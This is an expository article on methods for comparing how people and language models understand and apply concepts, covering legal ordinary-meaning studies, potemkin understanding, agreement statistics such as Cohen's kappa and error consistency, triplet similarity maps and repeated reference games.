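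GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats on 125 scenarios, although it did so in all nine on only five scenarios. Its answers changed most with the double negative, "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which the researchers acknowledge is hard for people too. In everyday English, a "yes" to "Is John not covered?" can also mean either that he is covered or that he isn't. The human participants answered only one version of the question, so their data don't show how often people would have contradicted themselves across the nine formats. But ambiguity is a weak explanation for the inconsistency of the two largest Llama models. When the statement they were asked to agree or disagree with changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered", the share of scenarios they judged to be covered changed by about 45 percentage points.

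Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people. For each scenario, they subtracted a model's probability of answering "not covered" from its probability of answering "covered", and checked how well this score predicted the share of people who said "covered". In its best format, GPT-4 accounted for 60% of the variation in that share and the largest instruction-tuned Llama for 52%. No other model accounted for more than 27%. GPT-4's scores matched the majority's answer 83% of the time, using the cut-off that best fitted the human answers.

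That 83% is optimistic in that a judge without a survey cannot know where to put the cut-off, but it may also be harsh, because the human majorities are uncertain. If 55% of all speakers would say that a policy covers a loss, nearly one in four samples of thirty people would show a majority against coverage. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore be on scenarios where people have no clear answer, but others are on scenarios where the answer was clear to most people. In one of these, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people's verdicts did.

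### Whether judges should use models anyway

Defenders of the practice can reply that judges make mistakes about ordinary meaning too. Martínez (2025) gave models and people questions about word meaning from real cases in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where a clear majority of laypeople agreed. The models predicted most people's answers about as well as judges who had used dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation, but no better.

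The two studies have similar numbers for GPT-4 but draw different conclusions from them. Martínez compares the model with the courts, which is reasonable if the question is whether courts would do worse by using one. Purushothama and colleagues object to relying on any tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time without a good indication of when. For measuring shared meaning, the relevant comparison is with ordinary speakers, because the model's wrong guesses about what they mean are just as wrong when judges also guess wrongly.

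A second defence is that critics have measured the wrong kind of instability. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that models' answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that he reported how spread out the answers were but not how often the verdict flipped. The objection is fair, because the verdict stays the same if paraphrases move the probability of "covered" between 0.80 and 0.99, but can reverse if they move it only between 0.48 and 0.52. However, Purushothama and colleagues did count reversals and found many. *Generative Gap Filling* also argues that lawyers can decide when to trust a model because its uncertainty can be measured, which is a reason to try several wordings before relying on an answer.

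James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein reply to the defenders in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). In Purushothama and colleagues' summary, the paper identifies two gaps. The reliability gap is that models may not give consistent and reproducible answers. The epistemic gap is that even a reproducible answer may not accurately measure what ordinary people understand.

Evidence from newer models fits this distinction. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up study by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios. With "reasoning", meaning that it worked through intermediate steps before answering, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its agreement with people was still lacking. Robustness also differs between models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* compares legal problems written in expert language with the same problems in a layperson's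 calm or distressed words. Across three frontier models, the effects of wording ranged from almost none to significant, so finding that one model is robust doesn't show that another is.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers with people's on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's, but they varied less and appeared to favour governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen person's answer about 94% of the time. Nineteen of the questions showed a statistically significant difference of this kind, but it reached 80% or more in one direction on only four. Detecting such a lean would require human answers, because a model might give the same answer however the question is worded.

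To check whether wording matters, the measurer should first ask the question several times in the same words. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that commercial models sometimes gave different answers about who should win a lawsuit even when the prompt stayed the same. Suppose a model calls the scooter a vehicle in 19 out of 20 repetitions of one question, but in only 11 out of 20 rewordings of it. The wording, rather than chance, probably explains most of the variation across the rewordings. The measurer should then report that the model has no stable answer, instead of counting 11 out of 20 as a "yes".

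She should also include as many reversed questions as plain ones, so that a habit of answering "yes" cancels out. She should choose all the wordings before she sees any answers. Otherwise, as critics of the courts' use of chatbots warn, an interested party can go "prompt shopping", rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want.

### When different tasks give different results

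Careful wording doesn't help if the type of task determines the result. In an early test of this, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) used three tasks to study how people and GPT-3 organize 30 concepts, half of them tools such as "hammer" and half reptiles and amphibians such as "gecko".

The first task was to list features, such as "has claws", and then check which features each thing has. The human data for this task came from an older study of Dutch-speaking Belgians. In the second task, 18 Americans made 3,600 choices about which of two things was more similar in meaning to a third. In the third task, ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. The researchers turned the answers from each task into a map on which similar things lie close together, then calculated how much of the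 variation in distances on one map could be explained by the distances on another.

The human maps were much alike, despite the differences in language, country and task. Feature lists and triplets shared 96% of their variation, feature lists and pair ratings 84%, and triplets and pair ratings 72%. How closely GPT-3's maps matched the human ones depended on which task produced them:

| | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
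|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-3's triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-3's pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 appears to organize tools and reptiles quite differently from people when measured only by pair ratings, but in much the same way when measured only by feature lists.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's triplets did not align with human judgements, but their own results, in the second row of the table, show better alignment than that. They also report that GPT-3's feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variation, the same as the lowest figure for any two human tasks. GPT-3's pair ratings were the main exception to this agreement, accounting for less than half the variation in the map from either its feature lists or its triplets.

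Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a common core of conceptual knowledge whatever the task, while a language model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text, including the instructions. This may be right, but GPT-3 could also have organized the concepts in a fairly stable way and been bad at expressing this as a number from 1 to 7. The agreement between its other two tasks supports this second explanation. So does a comparison of two maps based on its feature data. GPT-3 first listed features for each thing, which filled 786 of the 17,400 possible combinations of thing and feature. The researchers then asked it about every combination, in questions like "Are alligators ectothermic?", and it answered yes to 7,845. The map based on these answers matched people's better than the one based on the lists.

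The choice of concepts also makes high percentages easier to reach. Tools and reptiles are so different that two maps could have a lot in common just by separating them. Suppose that on each of two maps, distances average 1 between things of the same kind and 3 between a tool and a reptile, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. Even if the variation around these averages is unrelated across the two maps, the distances will correlate at about 0.80 and share 64% of their variation. Yet we could not use either map to predict whether the other party thinks a saw is more like an axe or a hammer. The human maps showed comparatively little structure within the two groups, so the 96% is weaker evidence of detailed agreement than it looks.

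Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating agreement separately within each category, as Ogg, Bose and colleagues did with their everyday words. In that study, GPT-4o's pair ratings matched people's much more closely than GPT-3.5's did, so later models improved at the task GPT-3 had done worst on. But the study used only that task, so we can't tell from it whether a newer model's ratings would agree with its own triplet choices.

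To check whether a result depends on the task, a measurer can give both parties at least two tasks and compare each party's results across tasks before comparing the parties with each other. Suppose the residents' triplet choices and pair ratings share 85% of their variation, while the model's share 40%. If the model's triplet choices then share 80% of their variation with the residents' triplet choices, the measurer can conclude that both group the devices similarly in the triplet task. She can't conclude that they think of the devices similarly in general, because using the model's ratings would have led to a different result.

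### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Performance on two tasks differs most strikingly when a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then recognized, when asked, that the words didn't rhyme.

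Their name for this, "potemkin understanding", comes from the sham villages that were said to hide the lack of real ones. Their argument that an exam can work for people and fail for models can be stated precisely. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that assigns each relevant example 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

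if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, the only people who get all the keystone questions right are those who understand the concept.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables; a poem with lines of five, eight and five; or any poem of three lines. Then asking whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku is enough to identify the people with the correct interpretation, because only they will say no. Such a question is called a keystone. But a model might accept lines of five, seven and five only when the poem mentions the weather. It would pass the test by rejecting the poem, but it would also reject many real haiku. This failure, in which a model answers the keystone correctly but misunderstands the concept, is called a potemkin.

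Keystones are valid tests for models if every interpretation a model might have is also one that some person might have. This condition is weaker than the one Mancoridis and colleagues give, which is that models' possible interpretations are the same as people's, because it allows for models that never make some of the mistakes people make.

The experiment treats a correct definition as a keystone. That assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful. The researchers acknowledge that a definition may not be enough, since a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times. They therefore ran a simulation in which models also had to classify several examples correctly before moving on to ten more questions, but this improved the results only modestly.

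Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that got each question right 95% of the time, independently, would meet it only 60% of the time. At 72.5%, about the average accuracy in the main classification task, it would do so 4% of the time. Still, the modest improvement suggests that a model's mistakes were spread across more than a few concepts. If they had been concentrated in a few, the additional questions would have screened those concepts out and the results would have improved a lot.

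The seven models differed in how often they misapplied concepts that they had defined correctly. The table gives each one's error rates, without the doubling used for yes-or-no tasks, and adds a further test, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was:

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Failed when producing | Failed when editing | Contradicted itself about its own example |
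|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result of this last test "incoherence" and double it as well, so GPT-4o's score was 0.64. They conclude that models fail partly because they hold conflicting notions of the same concept. This is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less so for the others. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, yet it failed more than half of the editing tasks. It may have interpreted some concepts consistently but wrongly, or its standard for success may have differed from the graders'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best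 at producing examples and among the worst at recognizing them afterwards. Incoherence and misapplication are evidently different faults, so a low score for one doesn't rule out the other.

The researchers also devised an automatic test that needs no human graders. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes new questions on the same concept, answers them and then grades its own answers. In one example, the question is how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. Claude answered that they would be third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading. Whenever a model's answer and grade conflict, at least one of them is wrong, so the researchers argue that counting the conflicts gives a lower bound on misunderstanding. The true amount may be higher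 because a model may also grade its own wrong answers as correct.

The average score on this test, also doubled, was 0.62, so the lower bound on the share of failures is 31%. Some of these failures may not be misunderstandings of the concept. A model can understand what a third cousin is and still lose count of the generations, as people do. The researchers also had models write slightly wrong answers on purpose, to catch any that approved every answer, and a model might fail to make its answer wrong enough. This could help explain why o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, contradicted itself 33% of the time on this test but only 1.5% of the time about its own examples (a doubled score of 0.03).

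A more serious weakness is the lack of a human comparison, since people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the mistakes are certainly like that, but we can't tell from a few examples how many are. For the psychological biases, models judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with the experts about some of those posts. In Durstewitz and Buehler's study, people's own definitions predicted their choices between examples rather poorly, so some gap between definition and use is normal.

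The fault that Mancoridis and colleagues describe is real, but we can't tell from their figures how much of it is specific to models. Suppose that, in a repeat of the test, a current model and a group of people all define the concepts correctly, but the model then misclassifies 25 examples out of 100 and the people misclassify 20. Only 5 points of the model's error rate would then need a special explanation. Measurers should also compare which examples each got wrong, because a model that fails on the easy ones would be a worry even if the totals were equal.

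The argument also assumes that every concept has a single correct interpretation. That is reasonable for "haiku" or "Nash equilibrium", but "vehicle" has no agreed boundary. People are evenly divided on whether a canoe is a vehicle, for example, so a researcher could calculate a potemkin rate for "vehicle" only from cases where people largely agree.

### What a model says matters and what changes its verdicts

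Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. The same distinction applies to concepts. A researcher can ask a model which features make something a vehicle, and can also work out which features affect how it classifies particular objects.

Suppose the model says that what matters most is whether a device replaces walking, and that a motor is a minor consideration. The measurer describes forty devices, ten for each combination of the two features, and asks which ones the park's ban on vehicles would keep out:

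| | Replaces walking | Doesn't replace walking |
|---|---|---|
| No motor | 0 of 10 banned | 0 of 10 banned |
| Motor | 9 of 10 banned | 10 of 10 banned |

The model's stated view was that replacing walking matters most, but its verdicts depend almost entirely on whether a device has a motor. Among devices that replace walking, 90% of those with a motor were banned and none of those without. Among motorized devices, the share banned was 90% for those that replace walking and 100% for the rest. If the residents had also said that replacing walking matters most, and had allowed most motorized walking aids, the model's stated view would have matched theirs but its verdicts would not.

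*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports three studies of what influences models' judgements about negligence, consent and contracts. In the negligence study, social norms influenced both people's and models' judgements more than economic considerations did, but they had a stronger effect on the models. Economic considerations also had a clear effect on the models, whereas in people the effect was only a statistical trend. The models ranked the two factors in the same order as people but weighted them differently, which a measurer who checked only the order would have missed.

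The models were also closer to laypeople's intuitions than to legal doctrine where the two conflicted. This is some evidence that they were not just repeating legal textbooks. But they may have learned from published research on how laypeople judge these situations, so a stronger test would use scenarios in which the relevant factors are new.

A system's answers to questions can still differ from what it does. A model might answer that the ban doesn't cover the mobility scooter, but keep the gate closed when it controls the lock and has to work from a camera image. The measurer should record its decisions at the gate, or in a realistic simulation, and compare them with its earlier answers about the same devices. If they differ, she should check whether it misidentified the scooter in the image before attributing the difference to its concept of a vehicle. She should also ask the residents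 to do both tasks, because someone who says in a survey that scooters are vehicles may still hold the gate open when a neighbour arrives on one.

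## Comparing how people and models apply a concept

To compare how the residents and the model would run the gate, a measurer needs a list of arrivals, decisions from both the residents and the model about each arrival, and a way to score how well those decisions match. Her choice of arrivals can affect the score as much as the model does.

### Choosing the cases

The list should include clear, borderline and new cases. Clear cases, such as a bus or a picnic basket, show whether the model has understood the task and has roughly the right concept. Borderline cases, such as a mobility scooter or a canoe, show where people and the model each draw the boundary. New cases, such as a motorized suitcase that its owner can ride, show how they extend the word to things they have probably never seen classified.

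People's answers should determine which cases count as borderline. Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues (2023), in *The Three Terms Task*, measured agreement on a two-way choice as the difference in votes between the two answers, divided by the total number of votes. When they asked which word was closer in meaning to "abacus", 22 of 24 people chose "calculator" over "chopstick", so agreement was (22 − 2)/24, or 83%. For "jean", 21 of 36 chose "denim" over "pant", so agreement was only 17%. The measurer could treat any case below 50% as borderline, provided she sets the cut-off before seeing the model's answers.

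A researcher can't use disagreement between models to estimate how much people disagree. Borghesani and colleagues also tested 14 sets of word vectors, including several versions of GloVe. The sets split eight to six over whether "coffeemaker" was closer to "creamer" or "hairdryer", although nearly everyone chose "creamer". All 14 sets placed "candle" closer to "candlelight" than to "lamp", but 10 of 33 people chose "lamp".

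Ideally, one group of people decides which cases are borderline and another supplies the answers to compare with the model's. If the same thirty people do both, any case on which they happen to agree will count as clear, and people will look more consistent on clear cases than they are.

### Collecting the verdicts

Where possible, the measurer should hide that she is testing a concept. A resident who notices that every question is about the word "vehicle" may start reasoning about definitions instead of using the word as usual. A model may recognize Hart's park sign and repeat what legal philosophers have written about it. To avoid both problems, she could ask for help with a visitor count and have each party sort arrivals into "vehicles", "animals", "luggage" and "other". This task also leaves out the ban, whose purpose influenced people's judgements in Tanswell and colleagues' study.

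Participants can sort the cases, name them or choose between them. Naming can reveal categories that the measurer didn't think to offer, but a resident who types "scooter" hasn't said whether a scooter is a vehicle. Choosing between items is useful when the measurer wants to know how a person or model groups things but doesn't need to know where a category ends.

Each person should see the cases in a different random order. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) points out that people may make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment, so a fixed order could make their mistakes coincide just because the same cases came last for everyone. The model should get each case in a new conversation, so that its earlier answers can't influence later ones.

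### Why borderline cases need their own score

Suppose a resident and a model judge 100 arrivals, of which 80 are clear and 20 are borderline. They agree on all 80 clear cases and 15 of the borderline ones:

| | Cases | Agreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Borderline | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 95 | 95% |

The 95% depends on how many clear cases, such as buses, the measurer put on the list. If she had used 20 clear cases and 80 borderline ones, the two parties would have agreed on about 80% of the list. The 75% agreement on borderline cases is a better measure of whether they draw the same boundary.

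That figure is also less certain than the 95%, because it comes from only 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The measurer also needs the noise ceiling for these 20 cases, which depends on how often two residents agree on them.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two parties who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree even if they know nothing about each other's reasons. Suppose a person and a model each call 80 of 100 arrivals vehicles, and give the same answer on 76:

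| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Person says no | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If their answers were unrelated, we would expect both to say yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of arrivals and both to say no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

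kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here, 0.25 describes the agreement more fairly than 76% does, because the table shows that the model rejected only 8 of the 20 arrivals that the person didn't consider vehicles.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a rate of copying. When both parties say yes equally often, kappa is the share of answers one party would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. Here, a model that copied 25% of the person's answers and said yes at random to 80% of the remaining arrivals would agree with the person on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76% of all arrivals. The copying is hypothetical,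 but it makes the size of kappa easier to judge.

Kappa is harder to interpret if one party says yes more often than the other. If a person says yes to 50 of 100 arrivals and a model says yes to 80, they can agree on at most 70 and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa can't exceed 0.4. If the model says yes to everything, kappa is 0 no matter how many of its answers match the person's. The measurer should report how often each party said yes.

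Borderline cases still need to be separated when agreement is corrected for chance. In the example with 95% agreement, suppose the resident says yes to 40 clear cases and 10 borderline ones, and the model says yes to 40 clear cases and 11 borderline ones. Chance agreement is then 50%, both overall and among the borderline cases. Kappa is 0.90 for the whole list but 0.50 for the borderline cases.

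### Shared mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues applied Cohen's formula to mistakes. For each item, they recorded only whether each party was right or wrong, and called the kappa of those records error consistency. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that the two parties get right,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose a person and a model each name 90 of 100 pictured devices correctly. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the pictures. If they share only one of their ten mistakes, they are both right on 81 pictures and both wrong on one, so their error consistency is 0. If they share seven mistakes, with the same accuracy, they are both right on 87 and both wrong on seven, so their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.67.

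Shared mistakes can be more informative than shared correct answers, because correct answers match however they were reached. A person who recognizes a bus by its rows of seats and a model that recognizes it by its number plate will both say "bus". Correctness can't explain why they would make the same mistakes, so if their mistakes coincide more often than chance predicts, they probably find the same items difficult for some shared reason. That reason may simply be that a photograph is blurred. Even then, shared mistakes don't prove that the person and the model use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two computer programs that sort lists by different methods but always produce the same result.

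In one experiment, people and image-recognition networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people, compared with 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network at the time. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network with a more brain-like design. These networks are too old to support conclusions about current systems, but the results show that models can resemble one another much more than they resemble people.

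Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for a later study of 52 image models. The gap between people and models remained, but many differences between individual models could have been due to chance. Their simulations suggest that even 400 trials leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 in error consistency. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per party, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, because a party that makes hardly any mistakes provides little to compare.

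### Making the same mistake

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. For example, if a resident calls a mobility scooter a wheelchair and a model calls it a moped, error consistency counts the answers as a match. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers to it must be the same.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes two systems that are about equally accurate, but one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. The paper proposes two further measures to detect such differences.

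Misclassification agreement is kappa calculated only on the items that both parties got wrong. Suppose a resident and a model misname the same 40 pictures and give the same wrong name for 24 of them, or 60%. If they would agree on 30% by chance, their misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.43.

Class-level error similarity compares the overall pattern of mistakes in each category. For example, 70% of the residents' wrong names for mobility scooters might be "wheelchair" and 30% "moped", while the model's might be 20% and 80%. The researchers calculate how far apart the two distributions are for each true category, combine the distances with more weight on categories that produced more errors, and define similarity as 1/(1 + total distance). The residents and the model don't have to label the same pictures, so the measure also works with older human data for which only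 the totals survive.

On 14 sets of distorted images, pairs of models generally made the most similar errors, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of one person and one model. Some images were so distorted that people were probably guessing, which would make people look less alike than they are. Many pairs had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images that both parties usually got wrong. Other pairs showed the opposite pattern, mostly where both parties were accurate and had few shared errors to compare. Researchers should therefore report both measures along with each party's accuracy.

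Xu, Bikakis and colleagues also found that models with similar errors tended to have similar internal representations, but they compared models only with one another, so the result may not extend to people.

All of these measures need an answer key, which disputed cases like the canoe lack. For such cases, it is simpler to compare the model's verdicts directly with people's, and to report how many people gave each verdict.

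### Turning choices into a map

A triplet task doesn't need an answer key. In the odd-one-out version, participants see three items and pick the two most similar, leaving the third as the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. In the other version, participants choose which of two items is more similar to a third, called the anchor. Participants don't give numerical scores in either version, so it doesn't matter if some would rate similarity more generously than others.

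Researchers turn the choices into a map by looking for an arrangement of items that fits as many choices as possible. Suppose a resident says that the mobility scooter is closer to the wheelchair than to the moped, and that the moped is closer to the car than to the scooter. On a line, we could place the wheelchair at 0, the scooter at 1, the moped at 4 and the car at 5. If a model's choices put the scooter closer to the moped than to the wheelchair, but still put the moped closer to the car than to the scooter, we have to move the scooter. If the other three items stay where they are, any position between 2 and 3 fits both of the model's choices. More comparisons would narrow this range.

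With many items, a computer starts with a rough map and repeatedly adjusts it, moving items closer together if participants judged them similar. Researchers hold back some of the participants' choices and check how well the finished map predicts them. In Suresh and colleagues' study of tools and reptiles, a three-dimensional map of people's choices predicted 75% of the held-back choices, the same rate at which people agreed with one another.

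That 75% isn't comparable with scores from the odd-one-out version, where guessing is right a third of the time instead of half. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates a noise ceiling of about 68% for one large set of odd-one-out choices. Predictions from the internal representations of Llama 3, a Meta language model, scored below that ceiling.

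Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, made maps of 128 everyday objects for 77 models. There are 341,376 ways to pick three objects from 128, but a map doesn't require all of them. A rule of thumb for the number of choices needed is

n × d × log₂ n

where n is the number of items and d is the number of dimensions. With 128 items and 30 dimensions, that is 128 × 30 × 7, or about 26,900. The researchers collected 35,000 choices from each model. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit a human one as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

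Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Larger models also matched people better, but size made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the models' other features. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on a test of general ability. FastText, a much smaller table of word vectors, did notably well, as GloVe did on pair ratings. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the human choices came from a study that used pictures, while the models read words.

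A map can be hard to interpret if nobody knows what its dimensions mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues addressed this by scoring each of 1,854 objects on 66 dimensions, separately for people and for two older models. Many of the models' dimensions had a recognizable theme, such as animals.

A single map also simplifies people's similarity judgements by averaging over differences in context and direction. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a kind of distance, because people's similarity judgements depend on context and aren't always symmetric. Someone may find a mobility scooter more like a car than a car is like a mobility scooter, but the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The same person may also match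 the scooter with the wheelchair after questions about walking aids, and with the moped after questions about traffic.

### "Cat, Rat, Meow"

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 fairly small language models with people, using word triplets from Borghesani and colleagues. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word. The researchers dropped the triplets on which people tied, leaving 2,539, and counted how often each model chose the same word as the majority.

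They obtained the models' choices in two ways. They asked the instruction-tuned models directly, and for all of the models they also calculated which word's internal representation was more similar to the anchor's. These are some of the results for instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Agreement of its answers with the majority | Agreement of its internal similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
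| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 57% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 69% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 70% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 83% | 82% |

People agreed with the majority 82% of the time on average, so the best models agreed with it about as often as a typical person did. The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote helped decide the majority.

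Model size greatly affected the models' answers but had almost no effect on their internal similarities. The smallest models answered no better than chance, even though their internal arrangement of the words was fairly similar to people's. A researcher who only asked questions would have concluded that small models organize words very differently from people, when the problem was largely in how they answered. However, the internal figures come from the layer of each network that best matched people, so they somewhat overstate the match.

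Instruction tuning improved the internal similarities of some models much more than others. The four Qwen models rose from 66–67% to 78–80%, while Llama 3.1 rose only from 81% to 82%. The researchers didn't collect answers from models without instruction tuning, so their study can't show how much tuning improves a model's answers. Studdiford and colleagues collected such answers and found that tuned models matched people better.

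The models were much worse at reflecting how far people disagreed. If a model represents words as people do, both options should be about equally close to the anchor when people are split, and one should be clearly closer when they agree. Linhardt and colleagues found only a weak correlation, below 0.4, between human agreement and how clearly a model's internal similarities favoured one option. Larger models did no better. This measure didn't use the probabilities that the models gave to their answers, which might have tracked human disagreement more closely.

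In some of the clearest mismatches, people and models seemed to use different kinds of similarity. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" was closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", but the internal similarities of every model without instruction tuning favoured "rat". People also matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models favoured "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose by association where models choose by type, but caution that a few examples can't establish this. The instructions didn't specify which kind of closeness to use, so neither choice is a mistake. Choosing "rat" also doesn't suggest that a model would apply "cat" to the wrong animals.

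### What applications reveal, and what they cost

Sorting shows where people and models each draw a concept's boundary, which ratings can miss. Because each judgment is about a particular case, the measurer can also look for features that the disputed cases share, such as a motor.

Ratings and choices sometimes agree. In a study by Borghesani and colleagues, participants chose between two words, then rated how close each pair of words was. They agreed more on the choice when the average ratings of the two options were further apart, with a correlation of 0.8. But they gave the ratings immediately after choosing, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

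Collecting human verdicts takes the most effort, since a model can easily produce millions of choices. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* describes a simulation of 20 million triplet choices from one image network. To measure agreement on borderline cases to within 5 percentage points, a measurer needs about 290 such cases if agreement is around 75%. If one candidate in five is borderline, she has to start with 1,450 candidates, and thirty verdicts on each would come to 43,500.

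She could reduce this to about 14,500 by having five people judge every candidate and 25 more judge only the 290 that look borderline. But she would miss some borderline cases, particularly those where one side has a clear majority. For example, if a case divides the town 70 to 30, all five people will agree about one time in six.

The choice of cases also depends on what she wants to know. If 2% of real arrivals are borderline, and the model and the residents disagree on a quarter of those but on nothing else, they will disagree about one arrival in 200. A random sample of arrivals would estimate this rate but contain few disagreements to study. To find more, she could select cases on which two theories of the concept make different predictions. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* did something similar by selecting triplets on which two maps gave different answers, then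 checking which map matched the human majority. Cases selected this way can show how two parties differ, but the rate of disagreement will be much higher than in a random sample.

She also has to vary the situation, because a list of device names leaves out much of what happens at a gate. A mobility scooter might arrive with a rider, folded in the boot of a car, or pushed by its owner because the battery is flat. The residents and the model could agree about the first case and disagree about the other two. Even if they agree about all three, their reasons may differ.

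## Testing shared meaning in repeated exchanges

In rating and sorting tasks, the people and the model answer separately, but at a real gate the resident could explain what she means by "vehicle" if the model misunderstood her. Researchers use reference games to study how two parties come to agree on the use of words. One player, the director, describes a target so that the other, the matcher, can pick it out from several items. In a repeated reference game, the same items come up as targets round after round.

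### How the game works

The items usually have no standard names. Many studies use tangrams, figures made from a few simple shapes that may look vaguely like a person or an animal. The players see the same figures in different orders, so the director can't just say "the third one". Researchers record how often the matcher picks the right figure, how long the descriptions are, and how far the players reuse expressions. One measure of reuse is

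reuse = content words shared with the previous description / content words in the current description

where content words are words like nouns and verbs that carry most of the meaning.

Suppose one figure looks a little like a person on their knees. After the first description, the matcher asks, "A hiker?" and the director says yes. The matcher picks the right figure in every round, and the descriptions change as follows:

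| Round | Director's description | Words | Content words reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone kneeling and facing left, with a big square on their back like a rucksack | 15 | – |
| 2 | The hiker kneeling with the rucksack | 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | The kneeling hiker | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | Kneeling hiker | 2 | 2 of 2 |

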